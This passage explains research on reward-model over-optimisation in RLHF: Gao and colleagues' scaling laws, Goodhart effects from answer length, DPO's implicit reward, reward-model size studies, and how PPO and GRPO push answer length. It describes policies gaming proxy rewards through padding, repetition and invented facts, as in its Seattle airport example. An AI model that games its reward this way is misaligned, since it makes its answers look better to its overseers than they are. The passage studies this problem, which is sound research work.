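The judge was the 6B reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT. Its score is the gold reward. A language model wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, and the answer with the higher gold reward always got the label "preferred". This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which Gao and colleagues kept 10% for testing. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The scores of these smaller models are the proxy rewards. (Two even smaller models did little better than chance, so the researchers left them out.)

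They then optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and recorded the gold reward throughout. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty. They shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, and they scaled the gold rewards to a standard deviation of 1.

### A curve with a peak

In every case the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the curves using $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For PPO, the gold reward is roughly

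$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

and for best-of-n sampling it is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty coefficient, which was also written $\beta$ in earlier formulas. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it stops rising.

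The simple model of length in the first section helps explain the square root. In that model, raising the mean length by $\Delta$ tokens adds $\Delta^2/2s^2$ nats of KL divergence, where $s$ is the standard deviation of length, so length rises by $\sqrt{2}\,s\,d$. With $s = 40$, each unit of $d$ adds about 57 tokens if only length changes. If the reward model adds a fixed reward per token, the reward then grows linearly with $d$. The proxy rewards in the experiment also ended up growing roughly linearly with $d$.

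Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different curves, so the formulas describe the results without explaining them. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). The PPO formula can't be right very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

To find the peak for PPO, set the derivative to zero:

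$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

The second derivative is $-\beta/d$, which is negative, so this is a maximum. Substituting $\log d^* = \alpha/\beta - 1$ into the formula gives its height:

$$R(d^*) = d^*\,(\alpha - \alpha + \beta) = \beta d^*.$$

The gold reward returns to zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$. At that point, $d$ is $e$ times $d^*$, and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Beyond that, the policy is worse than it was before training.

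This example uses made-up values to show how the peak moves when $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

| $\beta$ | $d^*$ | KL divergence at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL divergence where the whole gain is lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 7.4 nats | 1.36 | 55 nats |
| 0.4 | 4.48 | 20.1 nats | 1.79 | 148 nats |

A 20% fall in $\beta$ nearly triples the KL divergence at which the gold reward peaks, but raises the peak reward by only about a third. The peak is also fairly flat. Under the formula, a policy keeps 92% of the peak gain at twice the ideal KL divergence and 95% at half the ideal, but only 61% at four times the ideal. A developer therefore doesn't need to find the peak exactly, but training far past it loses much of the gain.

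### Reward-model size and data

Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$, which fell smoothly and roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. For PPO, $\alpha$ varied so little that Gao and colleagues could use one value for all sizes. Reward models of different sizes would therefore look similar early in training. At 1 nat, the formula gives a gold reward of $\alpha$ whatever $\beta$ is. A larger reward model helps later, because the policy can keep improving against it for longer. The largest reward model in the experiment had 3B parameters, though *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) has since compared reward models of 7B to 72B.

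With fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. With more data, all of them improved steadily, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger models did not pass the 2,000-comparison threshold much earlier than the smaller ones. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts other internal findings at OpenAI, so it may be specific to their set-up.

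Training on more comparisons reduced the reward model's loss further than repeating the same ones. A reward model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many training steps as the four passes, reduced it to 0.655.

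Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data, and found weak evidence for this. A later replication, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), suggests that loss predicts robustness poorly when the differences in loss are small. Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five 44M reward models that differed only in random seed. Optimising against the one with the highest loss did not lead to over-optimisation, while optimising against some with lower losses did.

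*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) provides a likely reason. The researchers pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes (220M, 770M and 3B), varying only the random seed, then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data. For Reddit summaries, accuracy on held-out pairs varied by less than a percentage point within each size. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time. The reward models' scores also diverged more as PPO moved the policy away from its starting point. Held-out pairs resemble the training data, so they don't test how a reward model scores the kinds of answers optimisation produces.

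### Policy size and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same, whether the reward model had 12 million or 3 billion parameters. This suggests that the larger policy did not exploit the reward model's errors sooner. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies are small by today's standards.

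In runs with a 1.2B policy and a 1.2B reward model, a stronger KL penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same as without the penalty. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, in that it could keep a policy from passing the peak in gold reward but could not raise that peak.

The penalty did raise the *proxy* reward at a given KL divergence. This agrees with the theory in the first section, where the optimal policy has the highest reward-model score possible for its distance from the SFT model. Without a penalty, some of the distance PPO moves from the SFT model comes from changes that don't affect the score. But in these runs, the penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence.

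Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on PPO's settings. Clipping already limits how fast the policy changes, so an explicit penalty might have less effect. Coste and colleagues report results consistent with theirs. With a single 44M reward model, they needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, and the final gold reward was much lower. A penalty that strong apparently stopped the policy well before it reached the best gold reward.

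### Two ways that length can mislead a reward model

Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues used answer length to illustrate two forms of the law.

In extremal Goodhart, length indicates quality among the answers the reward model was trained on. The reward model learns that longer is better, and PPO then produces answers longer than any in the training data, where the rule no longer holds.

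The simple model of length can be extended to cover this. Suppose that an answer $x$ tokens longer than the SFT average has a true quality of $ax - cx^2$, so that extra length helps at first and then hurts. SFT answers mostly lie near the average, where the curve is almost straight, so the reward model learns only the slope $a$. If optimisation then shifts the average length by $\sqrt{2}\,s\,d$, true quality changes by

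$$\sqrt{2}\,as\,d - 2cs^2d^2.$$

This has the same form as the formula for best-of-n sampling, with $\alpha = \sqrt{2}\,as$ and $\beta = 2cs^2$. If $s$ is 40 tokens and quality peaks at 100 tokens above the average length, the policy reaches that peak at about 3 nats. At 200 extra tokens, or 12.5 nats, quality has fallen back to its starting level, but the reward model's score has risen twice as much as it had at the peak. Only about one SFT answer in 160 is more than 100 tokens longer than average, so the reward model would have seen few examples of excessive length.

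In the second form, causal Goodhart, length and quality are correlated only because both depend on something else, such as how informative an answer is. PPO can then raise the reward model's score by padding answers, without changing their true quality.

These accounts predict different curves. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to behave much like random noise in the reward model. If the proxy reward is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, an answer's expected quality rises by only

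$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

for each unit of proxy reward. If the noise has half the variance of quality, two thirds of the apparent gain is real. The gain is disappointing from the start, but quality never falls. Since the gold reward did fall, Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, and so the $\beta$ term, mainly to extremal Goodhart. On this interpretation, the fall in $\beta$ with size means that larger reward models stay accurate further from their training data.

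The distinction affects which remedy should work. Developers can pause PPO, collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers and train a new reward model. If they do this in $k$ rounds that each cover a distance of $d/k$, and if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same throughout, the formula gives a total gold reward of

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

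The last term is the benefit of retraining. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, splitting the distance to the original peak into two rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.36 to 2.30. Gao and colleagues did not test this. The formula must fail for large $k$ because each round then covers a short distance, where the formula is unreliable.

Retraining doesn't change $\alpha$ in this calculation, so it doesn't recover the losses from noise or causal Goodhart. This result follows from the assumptions and may be too pessimistic about length. If the new comparisons paired padded answers with concise ones of equal quality, a new reward model could learn that padding has no value.

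Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that, in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, optimised policies actually wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better.

### What a simulated judge leaves out

The main limitation is that the gold reward counts as correct by definition. Real labellers make mistakes, and they may choose an answer that only looks like what they wanted. PPO can exploit those errors too, but a simulated judge's scores don't show the resulting loss in quality. For example, the 6B judge may have had its own length bias.

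One of the paper's examples, a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water, suggests a problem of this kind. Best-of-n sampling against a 12M reward model picked the right answer, "A sponge", at $n = 10$, with a gold reward of 0.48. At $n = 100$ it picked a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy reward to 0.90 and lowered the gold reward to −0.34. At $n = 30{,}000$ it picked a long sentence about potholes, which the judge scored at 0.55, slightly above the correct answer, though a person would be very unlikely to prefer it. One riddle is weak evidence about averages, and Gao and colleagues note that individual questions are much noisier than the overall curves.

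The judge and the proxies may also share errors, since all were built from GPT-3 models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the outputs that scored highest on one reward model were rated higher by other reward models from the same pretraining run than by those from different runs. Shared errors would make over-optimisation look milder than it is.

Gao and colleagues also didn't measure length, coherence or factuality, so their curves show that quality falls but not what is wrong with the answers. Coste and colleagues provide some evidence of this in their replication, which used a 1.4B Pythia policy, proxies of 7M to 1.3B and AlpacaFarm's 7B judge, which was trained on human preferences. They reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The gold reward again peaked and then declined, and the PPO answers they printed from runs with a single reward model were very long and repetitive.

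For example, when asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy correctly named Seattle-Tacoma, then said four times that it was a popular destination for travellers from around the world. Between these repetitions it described the airport as a hub, and it also invented two commuter rail lines. Over-optimisation seems to have harmed the answer's length, coherence and factuality at once, although a 1.4B model might well have invented the rail lines without it.

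To prevent over-optimisation, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models and used either the lowest of their scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods worked, according to the judge's scores, when combined with a KL penalty of only 0.01. The resulting answers about Seattle were less repetitive but no more truthful. They placed the airport 43 and 70 miles away, when it is about 14 miles from the city centre. All five reward models were trained on the same data, and models this small probably can't distinguish false distances from true ones.

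Reward models can also share a bias towards a particular length. *Helping or Herding?* reports that summaries became too short when the reward was consistency with the source text, and too long when the reward came from human preferences between summaries. Combining reward models did not prevent either problem, because they all made similar errors. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, PPO answers still approached the maximum length when the reward was the average of several models' scores with a penalty for differences between them. Using the lowest score as the reward kept answers shorter.

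Despite these limits, researchers still use simulated judges because they make large experiments affordable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used an 8B reward model as the judge for its smaller policies. It used GPT-4.1 Nano for its 2.8B and 3B policies, on the grounds that the judge must be more capable than the proxy.

### Similar curves without a separate reward model

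In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether direct preference optimisation (DPO) over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They ran each method with seven strengths of KL constraint and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

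Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, much as the gold reward had. The 1B models over-optimised almost immediately, while the 6.9B models over-optimised less, and hardly at all with IPO. Under loose constraints, the 6.9B models performed best after only a quarter of the training data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise describes over-optimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

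Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fitted the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for the rise and fall in win rate than for the logarithm in the PPO formula.

DPO uses no separate reward model, but the policy can still over-optimise an implicit reward, given by its own log-probabilities relative to the SFT model's. A limited set of pairs doesn't determine this reward for answers outside the data. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, where one labeller preferred the first to the second and another preferred the reverse. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy treats those two answers alike. It can do so by giving each a probability of one half, or by giving almost all the probability to the third answer, which nobody has judged.

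Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much the trained models relied on length. For answers $y$ of $\ell$ tokens from each model, they fitted

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} = \gamma\,\ell + \varepsilon$$

and calculated the share of the variation in the left-hand side that length explained. This share was much higher for the 1B model than for the two larger ones. It was also higher for models of every size when the KL constraint was tight. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited freedom to change, relies on the simplest feature that predicts the labels.

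If that is right and also applies to PPO, a strong KL penalty limits how much longer answers can get, but length may account for a larger share of the change that remains. Early stopping would have the same drawback. The largest policy in this experiment is also its own implicit reward model, so the results can't separate the effects of policy size and reward-model size, which Gao and colleagues could do.

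Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8B model with an extra term that discourages length, but it still over-optimised, with its win rate rising and then falling. The correction improved length-adjusted win rates, but under tight KL constraints the corrected model did worse than the standard one. They suspect that the correction may have made over-optimisation worse. One possible explanation comes from later runs by Lamparth and colleagues, in which a length penalty made answers more confident and less accurate.

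### How far to optimise with a given number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but could not fit a clean formula for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, released in September 2026, proposes one. It treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the average gain in gold reward is at most

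$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound has two parts, one from how far the policy moves and one from the data. A policy that moves $K$ nats can gain at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$. This is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The same expression gave the rise in length above, with $s$ in place of $\sigma$. For the second part, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and nothing in the data distinguishes the remaining answers from average ones. The best of $m$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, so more data raises the limit very slowly.

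The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With a smaller budget, the policy gains less than the data allows, while a larger one can't add any gain and risks over-optimisation. If $p$ is 0.01, the two limits meet at 7.6 nats for 100,000 comparisons and 9.9 nats for a million, so ten times the data allows only about 2.3 more nats and raises the greatest possible gain by 14%.

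The researchers used a 70B reward model as the judge and trained proxy reward models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward (the judge's score) that best-of-n sampling could reach on 128 test prompts. With the 0.6B proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The pattern held when they added random disagreement that changed about a third of the labels.

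These results are strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation with the 0.6B proxy and fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy, but each fit had only ten points. The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts.

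The larger problem for a developer using PPO is that the rule for the KL budget comes from the theory. The curve-fitting tested only how high the peak was, not where it occurred. The researchers used best-of-n sampling and reweighted samples, and they leave policy training and human preferences to future work. Their best-of-n results stop at about 8 nats. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve and to over-optimise, so a budget of 8 or 10 nats shouldn't be applied directly to PPO. Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3B policy, for example, wrote good summaries at 18 nats.

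## Larger reward models in runs of 2024 and 2025

Gao and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that a policy can train longer against a larger reward model before quality falls, but their largest reward model had only 3 billion parameters. Two teams have since trained policies against much larger ones. Both found that a larger reward model helped with reasoning, but their results on open-ended answers differed.

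### One policy and four sizes of reward model

For *Nemotron-Cascade*, released in December 2025, NVIDIA researchers built reward models from the 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They used each one to train the same 7B policy, AceReason-Nemotron, which had already learned mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning.

The researchers trained the reward models on 82,000 preference pairs, slightly more than half of them from two public sets of human comparisons. To make the rest, they had a stronger model answer a slightly off-topic version of the prompt and ranked its answer below a weaker model's answer to the real prompt. Like Singhal and colleagues' random pairs, these pairs should teach a reward model to reward relevance over polish.

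The optimiser was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without PPO's value model. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers (eight in NVIDIA's main recipe) and the reward model scores them. Every token in answer $i$ then gets the same advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and the others less likely.

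Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores, so scores of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 give the same advantages as scores of 0, 10, 20 and 30 (about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3). If a group's answers are about equally good, a reward model's slight preference for length can therefore determine nearly all of the advantage.

GRPO normally keeps PPO's clipping and a KL penalty. NVIDIA's standard recipe has no KL penalty and makes only one policy update per batch, so clipping never takes effect. The main explicit limit on length is therefore a cap of 12,000 tokens.

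A reward model that favours long answers rewards length under both PPO and GRPO, so output length should change in the same direction under both. The size of the change may differ, because PPO usually has a KL penalty and doesn't normally rescale the scores for each prompt.

Training against the 7B reward model tended to raise the reward by making outputs longer, while output length stayed much more stable with the 72B model. This description is qualitative and doesn't include how many tokens longer the outputs became with the 7B model. All the runs used the same recipe, so the token cap can't explain the difference.

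In the ArenaHard benchmark, a judge model compares a model's answers to 500 difficult prompts with those of a baseline model. A style-controlled version of the score adjusts for style, including length. The policy trained against the 72B reward model had the highest style-controlled score. The policy trained against the 7B reward model scored substantially lower with style control than without it. The researchers concluded that smaller reward models give more weight to style and less to overall quality. This is consistent with the strong correlations between length and score that Singhal and colleagues found in 7B models.

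Training against the 7B model also tended to collapse early. The researchers tried two remedies, both with a small KL penalty. The first gave every answer equal weight in an update, whereas the standard recipe gives every token equal weight. The second squashed the normalised scores into the range from −1 to 1 to reduce the effect of extreme scores. The table shows the best checkpoint of each run before it collapsed.

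| Training against the 7B reward model | Step | ArenaHard | With style control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weight per token | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Equal weight per answer | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Equal weight per answer, squashed scores | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

Weighting each answer equally narrowed the gap between the ordinary and style-controlled scores from 3.6 points to 2.1, and the researchers report that it suppressed large increases in length. Squashing the reward model's scores allowed 400 more steps of training. These steps raised the ordinary score by two points and lowered the style-controlled score by almost a point, so they seem to have improved style more than substance. Differences this small could be due to chance.

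With the 72B reward model and a newer 8B policy, the ordinary score was 91.0 and the style-controlled one 89.4. The gap of 1.7 points is about 0.19 in log-odds, against 0.08 to 0.20 for the runs in the table. It looks smaller in points because scores close to 100 have less room to differ. The evidence that a larger reward model reduces the reliance on style therefore comes from the runs with a shared policy.

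### Mathematics, verbosity and RewardBench

The choice of reward model also affected skills that this training didn't target. Accuracy on AIME25, a 2025 mathematics contest, was about 3% higher after training with the 72B reward model than with the 7B one. If that means percentage points, the gain is roughly one problem out of 30. Scores on programming tests differed by no more than 1%.

Preference training with the 72B model made some outputs shorter. On a set of programming problems, the newer 8B policy used far fewer reasoning tokens after this training, and its accuracy rose from 56.7% to 67.2%. The token cap is probably part of the reason for the shorter outputs. The reward model normally scores only the final answer, but if the policy hits the cap while still reasoning, the reward model scores the whole unfinished text, usually low.

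The same training made the policy worse at following exact instructions. On IFEval, which checks whether answers meet verifiable constraints, the 8B policy fell from 70.8% to 50.1%. The researchers attribute this partly to the reward model, which gives higher scores to qualities that people like even when they conflict with a strict constraint. A later training stage that rewarded meeting such constraints more than made up the loss.

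On RewardBench, the general test of reward models, scores rose with model size as expected: 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2. A three-point lead is of little use for predicting that one reward model will make the policy wordy and another won't.

Low-scoring reward models typically led to poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not necessarily produce the best policy. The researchers suggest that gains above 90 mean little because the test is nearly saturated, and that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation matters more at that level. Training also varies from run to run.

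RewardBench counts how often a reward model gives the better of two fixed answers a higher score. PPO and GRPO, however, respond to how the score varies among the policy's own answers, including by length. Two reward models can therefore make equally few mistakes on RewardBench even if one raises its score much more for each extra sentence.

### A 32B reward model that did worse on chat

A year earlier, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, used PPO to train the policy GLM4-9B against reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. About 40% of their data was open-ended chat, and the rest was mathematics and programming. They trained the reward models on preference pairs for chat, and to classify answers as right or wrong for mathematics and programming.

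The table shows accuracy when the policy wrote four answers per prompt during training. The first two tests cover mathematics, the next two cover science and programming, and MMLU covers general knowledge.

| | SFT model | PPO, 9B reward model | PPO, 32B reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 48.2% | 51.4% | 53.5% |
| GSM8K | 85.3% | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| GPQA | 27.8% | 30.1% | 32.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 21.0% | 24.0% | 24.3% |
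| MMLU | 71.4% | 71.0% | 70.4% |

On the four reasoning tests, the larger reward model led by an average of 1.6 points. With 16 answers per prompt, its lead shrank to 1.1 points. Larger policies benefited less, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. With the 32B reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9B policy to 1.9% for a 200B policy.

The order reversed on AlignBench, a Chinese test of how well answers suit users. Hou and colleagues removed its reasoning questions and report a clear advantage for the 9B reward model on the rest. They suggest that larger reward models may not learn human preferences better, and that they tend to overfit the noise in their training data.

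This explanation is plausible, because people often disagree about which answer is better, and a model with more parameters can more easily memorise arbitrary choices. NVIDIA's researchers also got their best reward models from a single pass through the preference data, as one would expect if longer training led to overfitting. But Hou and colleagues did not test it. They judged their reward models by best-of-n sampling on reasoning problems, which doesn't show how well each size predicted preferences outside its training data. If the 32B model had overfitted, it should have done worse than the 9B model on held-out chat comparisons.

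Answer length is another possible explanation. Hou and colleagues don't mention any correction for length or style on AlignBench. If their smaller reward model also made answers longer, as NVIDIA's did, and the judge favoured longer answers, the policy trained against that reward model could score higher without giving better answers. This is also untested, because their length curves compare optimisers, not reward model sizes.

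The two studies' results agree on mathematics, where a larger reward model probably recognises correct work more reliably. Their chat results don't clearly conflict, because the studies used different languages, policies, optimisers and tests, and only NVIDIA's test had a style correction.

Their preference data may also have differed in noise. NVIDIA's researchers dropped the pairs that annotators had rated as about equal from one of the human datasets, and such pairs are the most likely to have arbitrary labels. A larger reward model could therefore do better on their data and worse on noisier data. Gao and colleagues' curves can't test this, because their simulated judge's labels had no noise. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could train both sizes of reward model on the same pairs, with and without the near-ties, and compare the resulting policies at equal output lengths.

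### When the optimiser makes answers longer

The training algorithm may also contribute to longer outputs. Hou and colleagues ran GRPO with the same two reward models and got almost the same final scores as with PPO. With the 9B reward model, GRPO averaged 52.0% and PPO 52.3%; with the 32B one, GRPO averaged 53.6% and PPO 53.5%. Yet GRPO moved the policy further from the SFT model and lengthened its answers markedly more. The algorithm may not explain the whole difference, because they scaled down negative rewards to keep GRPO stable.

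In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the *BiasReducer* team) found a possible cause in GRPO's loss, which averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over answers. Each token therefore gets its answer's advantage divided by the answer's length. For example, if a policy writes four answers to a mathematics problem, and a rule gives 1 to the two correct answers and 0 to the two wrong ones, the advantages are +1 for the correct answers and −1 for the wrong ones.

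| Answer | Length in tokens | Advantage | Weight on each token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, short | 100 | +1 | +0.0100 |
| Correct, long | 400 | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.0100 |
| Wrong, long | 400 | −1 | −0.0025 |

Each token in the long wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty given to each token in the short one, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct answers, tokens in the short one get more reinforcement. Average length can rise or fall, depending on how often the policy is right.

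Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5B Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer as reward increased under both methods, but with GRPO they kept growing after the increase in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this, and the model trained with it gave much shorter wrong answers on the test problems.

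All five open-source PPO implementations that Liu and colleagues checked divide by length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that the division was carried over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every training text has the same length. Hou and colleagues used one of the five, OpenRLHF, so this division may not explain why their GRPO answers grew more than their PPO answers.

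Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, make a related argument about PPO. Let $T$ be the length of an answer, $\lambda$ the constant that PPO uses to estimate advantages, and $R$ the final reward minus the value model's last prediction. If the value model's predictions change little from token to token, the average loss per token for $\lambda$ below 1 is roughly proportional to

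$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$ and $R = -0.5$, the loss is 0.10 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.01 for one of 1,000. Training minimises the loss, so Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer answers when rewards are negative. When $R$ is positive, the loss is negative, and shorter answers have the lower loss.

In one test, a 1.5B reasoning model was trained with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer got the same reward of −0.5. The answers grew longer and the loss fell. The growth suggests that PPO itself can lengthen answers, since a constant reward can't favour long ones. The fall in loss is much weaker evidence for this, because the loss formula divides by answer length. The test covered only one small model and four problems.

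The formula depends on the division by $T$ that Liu and colleagues criticise. Without it, the total loss is about $-R/(1-\lambda)$, whatever the length. Another mechanism doesn't need the division. Under the same assumptions, a token $k$ places before the end has an advantage of about $\lambda^k R$. In the example, the advantage is −0.5 for the end marker, −0.18 for a token 20 places earlier and almost nothing for one 100 places earlier. The penalty for a failed answer therefore falls mostly on its last tokens, including the end marker, and the policy becomes less likely to stop there.

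Fatemi and colleagues prove a similar result for GRPO. They reject Liu and colleagues' account because a longer answer increases the number of terms in the sum as well as the divisor. This is a fair objection to the idea that a long wrong answer gets a smaller total penalty, since the total under GRPO is the same for every length. But each token still carries less weight in a longer answer, and both teams expect wrong answers to get longer and correct ones shorter.

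If they are right, training on problems that a model can sometimes solve should shorten its answers. Fatemi and colleagues trained the same 1.5B model with PPO on eight such problems, and its average answer length over four tests fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens. Average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, but only because of a multiple-choice science test. Accuracy fell by one to three points on the three mathematics tests.

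Other experiments support parts of this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and incorrect answers with a simpler fine-tuning method gave longer outputs than training only on correct ones. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct ones at 212, though on only 100 school mathematics problems. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is minor in GRPO, where correct and wrong answers roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers.

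The effect on length also depends on the starting model. In *GRPO-VPS* (2026), reinforcement learning lengthened the terse answers of a Gemma model and shortened the repetitive ones of a Qwen mathematics model. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that a policy trained with ordinary GRPO and rewarded only for its final answers ended up writing almost nothing.

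### The same effects with learned rewards

Most of this evidence comes from rewards that check for a correct answer. A learned reward model changes both arguments.

Fatemi and colleagues' argument about negative rewards needs the most care, because the zero point of a learned score is arbitrary. If every score fell by 5, $R$ would be the same as before once the value model had learned the new level. The effect depends on whether an answer scores better or worse than the value model predicted, so the pressure towards length should be strongest when the value model is too optimistic, for instance early in training. Developers usually start the value model from a copy of the reward model, which should limit the problem. The usual KL penalty also applies at every token, whereas the formula assumes that all the reward comes at the end.

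Dividing each answer's loss by its length still matters with learned rewards, but the effect can reverse. Suppose a group has a short answer of 100 tokens and a long one of 400, with advantages of −1 and +1 because the reward model scores the long one higher. The long answer gets 80% of the total weight in the update if every token has equal weight, but 50% if every answer has equal weight, as in ordinary GRPO. The division therefore weakens the push towards length when longer answers score higher, and the penalty on length when they score lower.

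NVIDIA's 7B reward model gave higher scores to longer outputs, while a rule that checks mathematics results often marks the longest ones wrong. This may explain why NVIDIA's researchers reduced length growth by going back to equal weight per answer, which Liu and colleagues removed for the same purpose.

GRPO also behaves differently when a rule gives every answer in a group the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. When Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on their four unsolvable problems, only the KL penalty still affected training, and outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. A learned reward model almost never gives exact ties, so GRPO would magnify small differences in reward, including those due to length.

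NVIDIA got different lengths from the same optimiser with different reward models, so the optimiser can't fully explain those results. Hou and colleagues used the same reward models with two optimisers and also got different lengths, which the reward model alone can't explain. Researchers who report longer answers after PPO or GRPO should ideally include a run with a constant or random reward to measure how much growth the optimiser causes by itself.

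### Recent practice

Some developers still train against learned reward models, as NVIDIA did for its released 8B and 14B models with GRPO and the 72B reward model. In *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI also used GRPO, but for general chat a language model checked each answer against a list of specific criteria, and the reward was the share it met. Two reports are too few to show what most developers do, and neither describes using PPO.

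Mistral AI's researchers raised the maximum output from 32,000 to 80,000 tokens because the old limit had cut off a noticeable share of outputs during training. Performance improved when the model could finish reasoning about the hardest problems. They treated extra length as useful for reasoning, whereas NVIDIA's researchers kept a tight cap on output length during preference training to discourage long outputs.

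A model trained against a list of criteria instead of a learned reward model may still learn to write more, since a longer answer can meet more of the criteria. When Wang and colleagues based the reward only on a checklist, the number of claims per answer more than doubled.

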